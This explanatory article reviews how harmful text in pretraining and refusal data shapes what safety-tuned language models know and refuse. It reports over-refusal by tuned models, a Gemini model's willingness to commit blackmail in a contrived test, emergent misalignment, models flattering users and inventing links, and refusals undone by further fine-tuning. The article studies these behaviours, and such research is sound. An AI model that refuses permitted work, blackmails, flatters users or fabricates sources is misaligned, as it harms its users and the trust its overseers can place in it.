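# Harmful content in pretraining data and alignment data: what safety-tuned language models refuse and what they still know

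## What a model learns from pretraining data and from alignment data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages, on very different kinds of text. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and many other things from an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. Later stages use far fewer examples, which people or other models have written and checked, to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them.

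The web text used for pretraining contains abuse, fraud, extremist writing and technical material that could help someone do serious damage. The alignment examples used later mostly show an assistant politely refusing requests for such material. A model trained on both may therefore refuse a request it knows how to answer. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, how an outsider could tell, and whether developers should remove the harmful text from the corpus or keep it and teach the model about it.

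### How the two stages work

Pretraining consists entirely of predicting the next token in a corpus, where tokens are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the token that did follow slightly more probable next time. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus. This formula treats harmful and harmless text the same way, so if the corpus contains a guide to defrauding pensioners, a model that can continue the guide gets a better score than one that cannot.

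Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer or decline questions.

Alignment data teaches the model how to respond, and it comes in two forms. The simpler form pairs a prompt with a good answer, which the model learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. When the prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal, and the part of training that uses such pairs is called safety tuning. The other form, a preference pair, gives a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on these pairs, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO uses the pairs directly, so developers don't first have to train a separate reward model to score answers, as they usually do in the older method,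 reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Neither form trains the model to forget anything. Both change which answers are probable after which prompts. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is not unlearning", though they have a stake in the claim because they propose an alternative. Removing information from the pretraining data has a deeper effect. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could reuse alignment methods, a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. The same paper identifies a third layer of control, the filters and policies that a company runs around a finished model, which can stop an answer from reaching the user but do not change the weights.

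### The difference in scale

SafeLM is a convenient example because Maini and colleagues published how they trained it. They built this small model, with 1.7 billion weights, to test safety measures during pretraining. They ran their harm classifier over 600 billion tokens of pretraining text. For the later tuning stage, they used UltraChat-200k, a public set of about 200,000 instruction dialogues, and added refusal examples that made up roughly a tenth of the tuning data.

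If each dialogue were 1,000 tokens long, the whole set would total 200 million tokens, roughly 1/3,000 of the text that went through the classifier. The refusals would make up about 1/30,000 of that text.

Large models show the same imbalance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, with 501 billion weights that anyone can download. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. For safety, the company trained a separate copy of the pretrained model as a "teacher" and later merged its behavior into the final product. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's supervised tuning data. Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the teacher's reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results.

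Training after pretraining can still be large, though safety is a small part of it. Reflection pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 graphics processors, then spent another four weeks on its main run of reinforcement learning, using about 10,500 processors. That run was for coding, reasoning and tool use.

A modest number of refusal examples can evidently change how a model responds across the board. Right after safety tuning, every version of the model that Maini and colleagues tested refused nearly everything on standard sets of harmful requests, including the versions with ordinary pretraining. In those versions, though, a little further training on school mathematics undid much of the effect. Coverage is more of a worry, because the refusals cover only the subjects that somebody thought to include, out of the almost unlimited range that people write about on the web.

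### Why harmful text survives ordinary cleaning

Developers spend heavily on cleaning their corpora, but mostly for reasons other than removing harmful content. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data pipeline of Marin, an open-source project to train language models. The pipeline starts with 18.71 billion documents from 152 open datasets. It removes duplicates, then 13.66 billion tokens of text that overlaps with the answers to standard benchmarks. It sorts the rest into 40 topics and five quality bands, and more than 1,000 small training runs help decide how often to sample from each group. These steps produce a better model for the same amount of computing, but none of them tests for harm, so a clear, well-organized account of something dangerous could receive a high quality score.

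Developers may also loosen crude filters to make their models more capable. Reflection tested a standard set of rules for discarding low-quality web pages on its own curated technical text. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in science, code and mathematics, so Reflection built less strict, subject-specific filters. This is the right choice for a company that wants a strong coding model, but it also lets through more specialist text of every kind.

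Developers who filter for harmful content have traditionally used lists of bad words and bad web addresses. Word lists flag novels that contain swearing but miss politely worded racist propaganda, and address lists miss harmful pages on respectable sites. Maini and colleagues compared several filtering tools with safety scores assigned by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two did very poorly. One was the profanity checker used for the Pile, a widely used public corpus, and the other was Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless). Because the scores also came from a model, some of the gap may reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful, but a filter that agrees so little with a careful reading is still unreliable.

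More sophisticated classifiers make stranger mistakes. One Llama model that the team tried gave a harm score of 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article had opened with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire. The team decided to run two classifiers and keep the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and in a web corpus even a low error rate means millions of misclassified documents.

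Even a perfect reader would make some errors, because harm depends on context. Maini and colleagues examined a catalog entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. People once bought such cards as souvenirs. The same image and caption serve the opposite purpose in a history lesson, and a filter that processes one page at a time has little information to distinguish the two uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds two difficulties that an English-speaking team can easily overlook. Web text comes in many languages, and content moderation reflects its designers' cultural biases. A filter can therefore be too lax with one community's writing and too harsh with another's, and an average error rate will hide both problems.

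Improving a filter is slow. Experiments on pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). To learn how a filter affected a model, researchers have to train the model both with and without it.

### The data safety report card

If cleaning always leaves some harmful content behind, the next best thing is to know how much. Maini and colleagues propose that every new pretraining dataset come with a two-part "data safety report card".

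Classifiers rate a sample of documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the first part of the card shows the share of documents at each score. The second part shows how often harmful phrases occur per million tokens. To count them, the team merged two existing lists of harms into 14 categories, wrote a set of telltale word sequences for each, and searched the data with a fast search tool. The two parts agree reasonably well. Slices of the data with lower harm scores also contain fewer of these phrases, which is some reassurance that the scores measure something real.

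The phrase counts have the same weakness as word lists, since a threat and a court report about the threat can contain the same words. The scores depend on the model that produced the labels. Neither measures what a model would learn from the text, and a rare document with real technical content may matter more than a thousand crude insults. The card would still let a buyer or an auditor compare two corpora on the same scale before anyone pays for training, which the usual practice does not allow.

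### What developers disclose about filtering

Some leading developers filter harmful material out of pretraining data, so the contrast between a dirty corpus and clean alignment data is a matter of degree. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a common family of safeguards meant to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of a model altogether, and gives data filtering during training as an example. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey by the research institute GovAI, lists pretraining filtering among five current practices, along with post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. The survey covers extreme misuse, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer may filter for those but not for harassment or fraud.

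Knowing that a practice is in current use tells an outsider little about any particular model. Developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, observes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that companies' published safety frameworks name general measures, such as training a model to refuse, but leave out the specifics.

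Beam is a useful case because Reflection discloses more than most developers. Beam's introduction states that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information), but the section on safety filtering describes something narrower. Reflection removed duplicates to reduce memorization, scrubbed sensitive personal data, and filtered out "not safe for work" material, a label that usually means sexual content. The company promises detection tailored to individual harms in future training.

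That section does not give the amount of text removed, the classifier, the threshold, the error rates or the languages covered, although the same report gives the peak learning rate to nine significant figures. Reflection presumably has the filtering numbers too, or could produce them with little work, and a report card of the kind that Maini and colleagues propose would include most of them. Without knowing which content was removed, someone who reads "filtered harmful content" in a model's documentation can't assume that the phrase covers weapons.

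### Knowledge and propensity

So far we have used "harmful" for two different things, and the evidence on them differs. Hazardous knowledge means facts and skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to work with a dangerous virus. Harmful propensity means a tendency to produce harmful output, such as abuse, and a model can have one without the other.

Beam's refusals are a poor guide to what it knows. It declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on Reflection's own conversational safety tests, but it also scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared. The test has 100 written questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity specialists. Expert biologists scored 31% on questions chosen to suit their own fields. Beam's knowledge is unsurprising, because none of the filtering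 that Reflection describes targeted virology. A high score on a written test does not prove that Beam could guide a novice through an experiment.

Ziosi and colleagues write that early evidence suggests data filtering may robustly keep knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering out of a model, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A plausible reason is that an advanced laboratory method appears in comparatively few documents, and a model that has never encountered it will struggle to invent it. Insults require only ordinary words and some knowledge of people, which any usable corpus contains.

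*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* seems more optimistic. It states that pretraining data engineering can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Data engineering includes adding and rewriting text as well as removing it, and removal may well work better on knowledge, while addition works better on conduct. Anyone who reports that filtering "works" or "fails" should therefore say whether they measured knowledge or conduct.

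### Three measures

Most of the evidence on refusals and knowledge comes down to three measures.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is better. The word "attack" is a little misleading, because many of the requests are direct. Researchers can also measure this rate for a base model by recasting the requests as passages for it to continue, as Maini and colleagues did.

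Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so the two rates should be read together. In Reflection's tests, Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests and over-refused the other 18.5%, while its attack success rate was about 11%. Training that lowers one rate tends to raise the other. When Reflection trained its safety teacher with reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The later merging step partly reversed both changes.

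Comparisons between reports need care, because each team decides what counts as a refusal. Reflection's graders count a "pivot", where the model steers toward something safer, as a success on a harmful request and a failure on a harmless one. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort replies to harmless requests into four grades and counted partial refusals as over-refusal. A difference of a few points between two reports' figures may come only from the grading.

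WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Its questions stand in for weapons-related expertise without requiring the dangerous details themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. A high score shows that a model can recognize the right fact, which takes much less than carrying out a plan. WMDP scores can change independently of attack success rate, which makes the test useful here. If safety tuning lowers the attack success rate but leaves the WMDP score unchanged, the model has learned to refuse without losing the knowledge the test covers.

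## Building refusal data: what is removed on purpose and what drops out by accident

Alignment data is far cleaner than web text, but it still contains harmful material, because developers normally have to show a model examples of the requests they want it to refuse. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a typical refusal set, CB-Safety, from a public collection of about 5,000 harmful instructions on subjects such as illegal activities and hate speech. Each instruction originally came with a detailed harmful answer. The team replaced every answer with a refusal but kept the harmful instructions.

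The refusals usually discuss the harm too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from another public safety dataset and found that most refusals give a reason, which is hard to do without mentioning what is wrong with the request. In preference data, the rejected answer in a safety pair may be the harmful answer itself. "Clean" alignment data therefore means data that doesn't teach the model to give harmful answers, and some widely used datasets don't meet even that standard.

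### Three kinds of removal

Suppose a developer's raw collection includes a request for help with a scam aimed at pensioners, and an answer that provides it. The model's pretraining data already included material about such scams. The developer's choice of what to delete determines what the model learns next.

The developer can keep the request and replace only the answer with a refusal, as in CB-Safety. Training then makes the model more likely to refuse this request and others like it, but leaves its knowledge of scams unchanged. The model may also learn an unwanted association between refusal and the harmless words that make up most of the request.

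If the developer deletes the request along with the answer, the example has no effect on training. The model's response to the scam request then depends on the rest of the dataset. Refusals about other kinds of fraud may carry over, but if the closest examples are cheerful answers about writing to elderly customers, the model may well write the letter. Someone inspecting the finished dataset will find nothing harmful about pensioners and could easily take that as a good sign.

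A developer can also delete every safety-related request and every refusal from the data. OpenAI did this to produce a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this version for research in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The scam request never appears in the filtered data, but the reward training pushes the model toward answering any request, which would include the scam.

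Helpful-only models let researchers isolate the effects of safety training. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, makes a model broadly malicious even if it never learned to refuse. It did, and with supervised tuning the effect was about as strong as in the ordinary GPT-4o. Before this training, the helpful-only model was not generally malicious. Its 7% score on their 44-prompt misalignment test came from a few narrow areas, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

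OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of another of its models, o3-mini, without safety data, but the model still refused requests in some domains. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The web now contains many chatbot refusals, so pretraining is a plausible source. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a model will never refuse just because its tuning data contains no refusals.

Some developers have removed refusals to raise test scores. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) combined conversations from their own chat app with a public dataset, then deleted the refusal-style answers, which made up about a third of the data. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model tuned on the remaining data scored 49.3 on a broad knowledge test, against 45.6 with the refusals included, and 12.2 against 9.2 on a coding test. The title overstates the result, because Llama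 2 scored 14.0 on the coding test before any tuning, so both datasets made it worse at coding. The paper's four tests all measured knowledge and ability, so they don't show how the model handled harmful requests. The team had one good reason for the deletion, since many of the refused requests were not inappropriate, but writing proper answers to those requests would have fixed the problem without discarding the other refusals.

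### The coverage gap

Prompts can also drop out of refusal data by accident. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found this in a common method where the model being trained writes its own refusals. Developers like this method because training on another model's answers can change how the trained model normally writes.

The team worked on political persuasion with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. First they generated tens of thousands of requests that the model should refuse. They gave each request to Qwen with an added instruction to refuse, and a guard model called WildGuard checked whether the reply was a refusal. The pipeline added the request and reply to the training set if Qwen had refused and discarded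 both if it had complied.

In the team's notation, Ω is the set of all political prompts and H is the part of Ω that the model should refuse. The data pipeline is a function f, and f⁻¹(Ref) is the set of prompts for which the pipeline produced a verified refusal. The prompts that fall out form the drop set:

D = H \ f⁻¹(Ref)

D contains every prompt that the model should refuse but for which there is no acceptable refusal to train on. With one attempt per prompt, the pipeline produced verified refusals for 32,284 of 40,293 prompts. The other 8,009 (19.88%) went into D.

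The lost fifth of the dataset is unlikely to be a random sample. A prompt ends up in D because the model complied with it despite an explicit instruction to refuse, so D probably contains many of the prompts the model most needed to be trained on. Losing a random fifth of a large dataset would do little damage, since the remaining prompts would resemble the lost ones. The problem is also invisible in the finished dataset, because every row shows a successful refusal. The team kept no record of the lost prompts in its earliest build.

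### Filling the gap

López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs and a combination of them. Graft, the one that takes less work, attaches a generic refusal that the model wrote for another prompt to the failed prompt. This closes the recorded gap completely, but the difficult prompts get stock refusals with no reason specific to the request. Graft also can't supply missing answers to harmless prompts, since a useful answer has to address its own question.

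Escalate retries each failed prompt, up to four levels in all, first with the same instruction and then with a more forceful one. It left 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. That build retained 40,401 prompts, slightly more than the 40,293 in the single-attempt build. The combined method runs the retries first, then grafts refusals onto the prompts that still lack one.

There is little evidence that fuller coverage makes a model safer. The team makes no claim about which strategy works best, and its results differ by model. In one comparison, they trained two models on repaired refusals plus the same set of ordinary helpful answers. After 12 passes through the data, Qwen refused 84.2% of harmful political requests with Escalate and 79.5% with Graft. A second small model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, refused 54.4% with Escalate and 79.2% with Graft. At minimum, Escalate and Graft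 seem to restore training examples that a developer would otherwise lose unknowingly, but it is still unclear how much those examples contribute to safety.

### Refusing too much

Before training on the repaired refusals, Qwen refused 9.47% of harmful political requests. After four passes through the Escalate data, it refused 84.75%. The training also helped on subjects it didn't cover. On three broader sets of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

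Training on a dataset about political manipulation had largely taught Qwen to refuse anything that looked suspicious. This also explains its low rate of unsafe answers, which on its own would suggest that the model had become safe in general. The over-refusal test, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as questions that use violent words in an innocent sense. Qwen refused 2% of them (5 prompts) before training and 74% (185 prompts) afterward.

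The usual remedy is to mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals with ordinary next-token prediction, but on the harmless examples they minimized the divergence Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training, respectively, assign to each possible next token. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more, so this part of the training keeps the model close to its old behavior on harmless requests.

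With helpful answers from an outside dataset, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% after four passes. The rate fell to 5.2% when Qwen wrote its own answers to nearly the same prompts and WildGuard was used to confirm that they were not refusals. The share of unsafe answers on the broader tests rose modestly. The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of checking them, because both changed at once.

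The team also made FakeHarm, a set of 11,955 harmless prompts with alarming wording, including figures of speech, historical questions and phrases like "liquidate assets". FakeHarm cut over-refusal sharply. Its effect on harmful requests is less clear. According to the paper's main text, unsafe answers fell compared with refusal-only training, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero.

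### Pairs on either side of the line

A more precise tool is a pair of prompts about the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In one example from López-Ávila and colleagues, both prompts concern a border agency and a refugee policy. The harmless prompt asks what role the agency played, and the other asks for a one-sided condemnation of the agency. Many people would want an assistant to write the condemnation too. The researchers acknowledge that whoever deploys the model has to choose where to draw this line, and their method only teaches the model whichever line they chose.

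The test set was 1,539 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts kept out of training. A model trained on single-attempt refusals alone refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts and 32.94% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts to the training data, each a counterpart to a harmful one, cut refusals of harmless prompts to 4.16% and of harmful prompts to 87.72%. The model therefore answered about 443 more harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. That is probably an excellent tradeoff for a civics tutor, whose users mostly ask ordinary questions, but it looks much worse where a single failure could be serious.

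Adding verified harmless counterparts also helps mainly near the political line. In a later comparison on both Qwen and the DeepSeek model, it greatly reduced refusals there but left XSTest scores almost unchanged. The table below gives results for three of the team's Qwen mixtures after 12 passes, each averaged over two training runs.

| Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Harmful half of pairs refused | Harmless half of pairs refused | XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers on broader tests |
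|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only (Escalate) | 83.6% | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Single-attempt refusals and the model's own helpful answers | 76.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Single-attempt refusals, outside helpful answers and harmless counterparts | 74.8% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

Models trained on either mixture with harmless data keep most of their political refusals, but their rate of unsafe answers on other subjects rises back to around 20% (last column), close to the untrained model's 26%. Most of the apparent spread of safety from politics to other subjects seems to have come from a general habit of refusing, which the harmless data removed. A developer who wants refusals on other subjects should include those subjects in the data.

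ThinkSafe, the earlier recipe that López-Ávila and colleagues built on, supports this. It trained the same model on general harmful prompts. According to their paper, ThinkSafe's published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three tests, with only 1.2% over-refusal, although the two teams may have used different subsets of the test prompts.

All of the López-Ávila results concern one topic. The team built a second dataset about religion but did not test a model trained on it. The mixtures differ in more than one respect, so the table doesn't show the effect of any single ingredient. XSTest over-refusal scores also changed by up to 8 points when the team repeated a run with a different random seed. That variation is far too small to explain the drop from 32.94% to 4.16%, but it could explain small differences between mixtures.

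### Why matching prompts work better than generic ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why paired prompts work. Most of the language in a harmful request is harmless. If someone asks how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents, then filing cabinets, offices, documents and the phrase "explain the steps" appear next to a refusal in the training data. Xue and colleagues call this harmless content a refusal trigger.

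To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless content remained. The filing-cabinet request became a question about getting documents out of a cabinet legally and securely. Before safety tuning, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts. After tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in general helpful data reduced the rate only to 71.4%. The team then paraphrased the rewritten prompts to make them less like the originals. Under the mixed training, the model refused 45.4% of the most distant paraphrases, which fits the idea that refusals spread to prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

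The remedy was to train the model to answer the rewritten prompts. The team compared 248 of these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The Llama model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems when trained with the Alpaca examples, but only 1.0% when trained with the 248 rewritten prompts. Attack success rates on three harmful test sets rose from 0–1.4% to 2.1–8.0%, a drawback similar to the one López-Ávila and colleagues found.

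With the matched prompts, the model still refused 59% of a difficult over-refusal test. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded in unusual ways. Even so, 248 well-chosen examples beat a set about 90 times larger. For someone who can add only a limited amount of harmless data, the obvious place to start is with harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones already in the set.

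### Preference pairs that reward the wrong answer

Besides lacking useful examples, a dataset can contain examples that teach the opposite of what its makers want. The interpretability company Goodfire found many of these in Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2, the research institute that makes the open Olmo models. In some pairs, the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses.

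Nobody can read 260,000 pairs closely, so the company built a tool to search them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers run both answers in each pair through a language model and use a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which a person can label. One feature might be active when text refuses something, another when it uses bold type. The researchers then group related features and check which groups are more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. DPO should strengthen those groups and weaken the others.

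When the team ran the training, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt accounted for only 58%, partly because some of those prompts made up only about a thousandth of the data.

Preference training raised general ability in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights but, as predicted, also made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account, traces this willingness partly to preference pairs in which the request uses a fictional setting as an excuse. Ai2 (2026), which published the finding on its own site, also attributes "part of the regression" to such pairs. The models refused fewer harmless prompts too, so some of the change was a general shift toward answering, which most users would welcome.

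The search found faults that few people would have thought to test for. Training on the preference data made models add more links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of those links were invented. Models also became more likely to flatter users who offered nonsensical theories of physics, and to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Goodfire calls the fan fiction cluster very unwelcome, but the stories are harmless, and the rejected answers were refusals that many users would have found silly. It is therefore hard to say what counts as an error in such data.

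Goodfire, which sells a platform built on this research, describes training on the "debugged" data as improving both safety and performance. The paper's results are somewhat less favorable. Bhalla and colleagues tested several repairs and found that only reward shaping consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping keeps the data but changes the training signal, so that the model is rewarded less for answers that show an unwanted feature or more for answers that show a wanted one. Deleting bad pairs can at best stop a model from learning to comply, since it can't teach refusals that were missing from the data.

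For the odder habits, the team's best repair gave a statistically reliable improvement only for the invented links. To remove the fan fiction, the team searched for telltale text and deleted the matching preference pairs, but preference training still strengthened the habit somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised tuning data from the previous stage. They think the model already had the habit and that other, related preference pairs were enough to bring it out.

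### Why filtering out a trait often fails

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty with its Gemini models. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from June 2026, the team reports that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from supervised tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. (SFT is short for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.) They list seven possible reasons:

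1. The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalizes from those to stronger forms.
2. The answers carry hidden traces of the model that wrote them, and a new model with the same starting weights absorbs its traits even from unrelated text.
3. The model learned about a character called Gemini during pretraining, and tuning data that identifies it as Gemini brings in the whole character.
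4. The model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would write them, and that kind of assistant also has the trait.
5. The tuning prompts don't cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
6. Certain prompts distort the model's behavior however good the answers are, as a dataset made up only of trick questions might.
7. Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no tuning data would remove it.

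To narrow these down, the team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. One was negative emotion, which they measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong. Another was date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is 2026. The third was a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The team tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's tuning data, varying only the teacher, the model that wrote the example answers. The tuned model showed date confusion and blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. It showed neither with Olmo's original answers, which came from other models, and answers from two further Chinese models gave a similar result. This rules out the seventh explanation for these two traits, since different tuning data did remove them. It also counts against the second, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not share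 starting weights. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

The next experiment compared deleting examples with replacing them. For date confusion, the team picked out the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Each trait appeared when Gemini answered only the selected prompts and the Olmo data supplied the other answers, and it went away when the sources were swapped. But when the selected prompts were dropped and Gemini's answers to everything else were kept, the trait stayed almost as strong as before.

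Google DeepMind thinks that when examples of a behavior are deleted, the model falls back on neighboring behavior, whereas a replacement answer gives it something else to do in that situation. The team still can't identify which features of the remaining data carry the trait, and either the first or the fourth explanation on the list could account for the result.

These traits are not refusals, and the team calls its results preliminary, so applying them to safety data takes some inference. The results do fit the scam request example from earlier in this section. Deleting the request leaves the model's response to chance and nearby examples, whereas putting a good refusal in its place at least gives the model an example to follow. The same reasoning favors repairing a coverage gap over accepting it, though López-Ávila and colleagues haven't shown how much a repair helps.

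Replacing answers carries its own risk, because the new answers can also pass on their author's behavior. The 10,000 prompts included 89 from a public safety dataset that at least one of the two teachers had refused. When the team used Gemini's answers for those 89 and the Olmo data for everything else, the tuned model became more likely to commit blackmail, even though the swap changed less than 1% of its training examples.

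## Checking which harms the tuned model refuses

To find out which harms a tuned model refuses, someone has to send it many kinds of harmful requests and see which ones it answers, because the refusal data shows only what the developer tried to teach. Failures tend to cluster, so a model with a high average refusal rate can still fail often on a particular subject or in a particular language.

Clusters form because a model can apply the skills it learned in pretraining to almost any subject, but its refusals carry over only to requests that it treats as similar to its safety examples. Its blind spots are among the harmful requests that it can answer and does not refuse. These requests are not always the ones in the coverage gap described in the previous section. A model may refuse a prompt that is missing from its training data, because the data includes similar examples, and may answer one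 that the data seemed to cover.

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named this problem "mismatched generalization" in 2023, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). It also occurs outside chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a small study with one wording per task, reports that refusals learned from text do not always carry over when a model controls a robot.

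### Do example counts predict the gaps?

If blind spots came simply from a shortage of examples, a developer could find them by counting the dataset's examples of each harm. Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether they do.

In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) tested four safety-tuned models built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Other researchers had made three of them, and the team had made the fourth earlier with its own method, SACPO. The team sent each model 4,488 harmful requests, 68 from each of 66 narrow categories, and reported the results in 16 broader categories. Two guard models, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, scored the answers. All four models scored worst on adult content with both guards.

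By MD-Judge's scores, safety tuning with SACPO raised the share of safe answers from 29.9% to 55.9% for adult content requests, and from 22.8% to 94.1% for requests that invaded someone's privacy. The number of examples for each harm would not have predicted this gap. PKU-SafeRLHF, the public preference dataset that the team inspected, has about as many examples of adult content as of other harms, and their quality was not especially low. The starting model was not unusually bad at adult content either.

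The measured size of the weakness depends heavily on which guard model rates the answers. For one of the four models, MD-Judge rated 62.3% of the adult-content answers safe, while Llama Guard 3 rated 92.6% safe. Some of that gap probably comes from disagreement about what counts as harm. The test questions include one about how the model feels about bondage, which many people wouldn't consider harmful.

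Training-example counts predicted refusals better in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). The team used DPO on cleaned preference pairs to train three models of 8 to 9 billion weights that lacked their original safety guardrails. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into 11 harm categories. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data had a combined harmful-answer rate of 29.7%, against 16.5% for the rest. The table shows the named categories, and its last column comes from a different training method applied to the same data.

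| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard DPO | Harmful answers, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
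| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under standard DPO, categories with more training examples tended to have fewer harmful answers, but the rank correlation across these 11 categories is only about 0.34. It rises to about 0.78 when the child sexual abuse category is excluded. That category had the fewest examples and no harmful answers, perhaps because the models still refused such requests before training. Illegal activity is a milder exception in the other direction, with a 21.6% failure rate despite having a quarter of the data.

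The results in the last column are the best reason not to rely on counts of training examples. Staged training used the same pairs in order from easy to hard, and between stages it updated the frozen copy of the model that DPO uses for comparison. Harmful answers in the categories with few examples fell from 29.7% to 7.5% without any new examples. Low counts can help identify categories to test, but a high count is not a good reason to skip one.

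### What removing suspect data fixed

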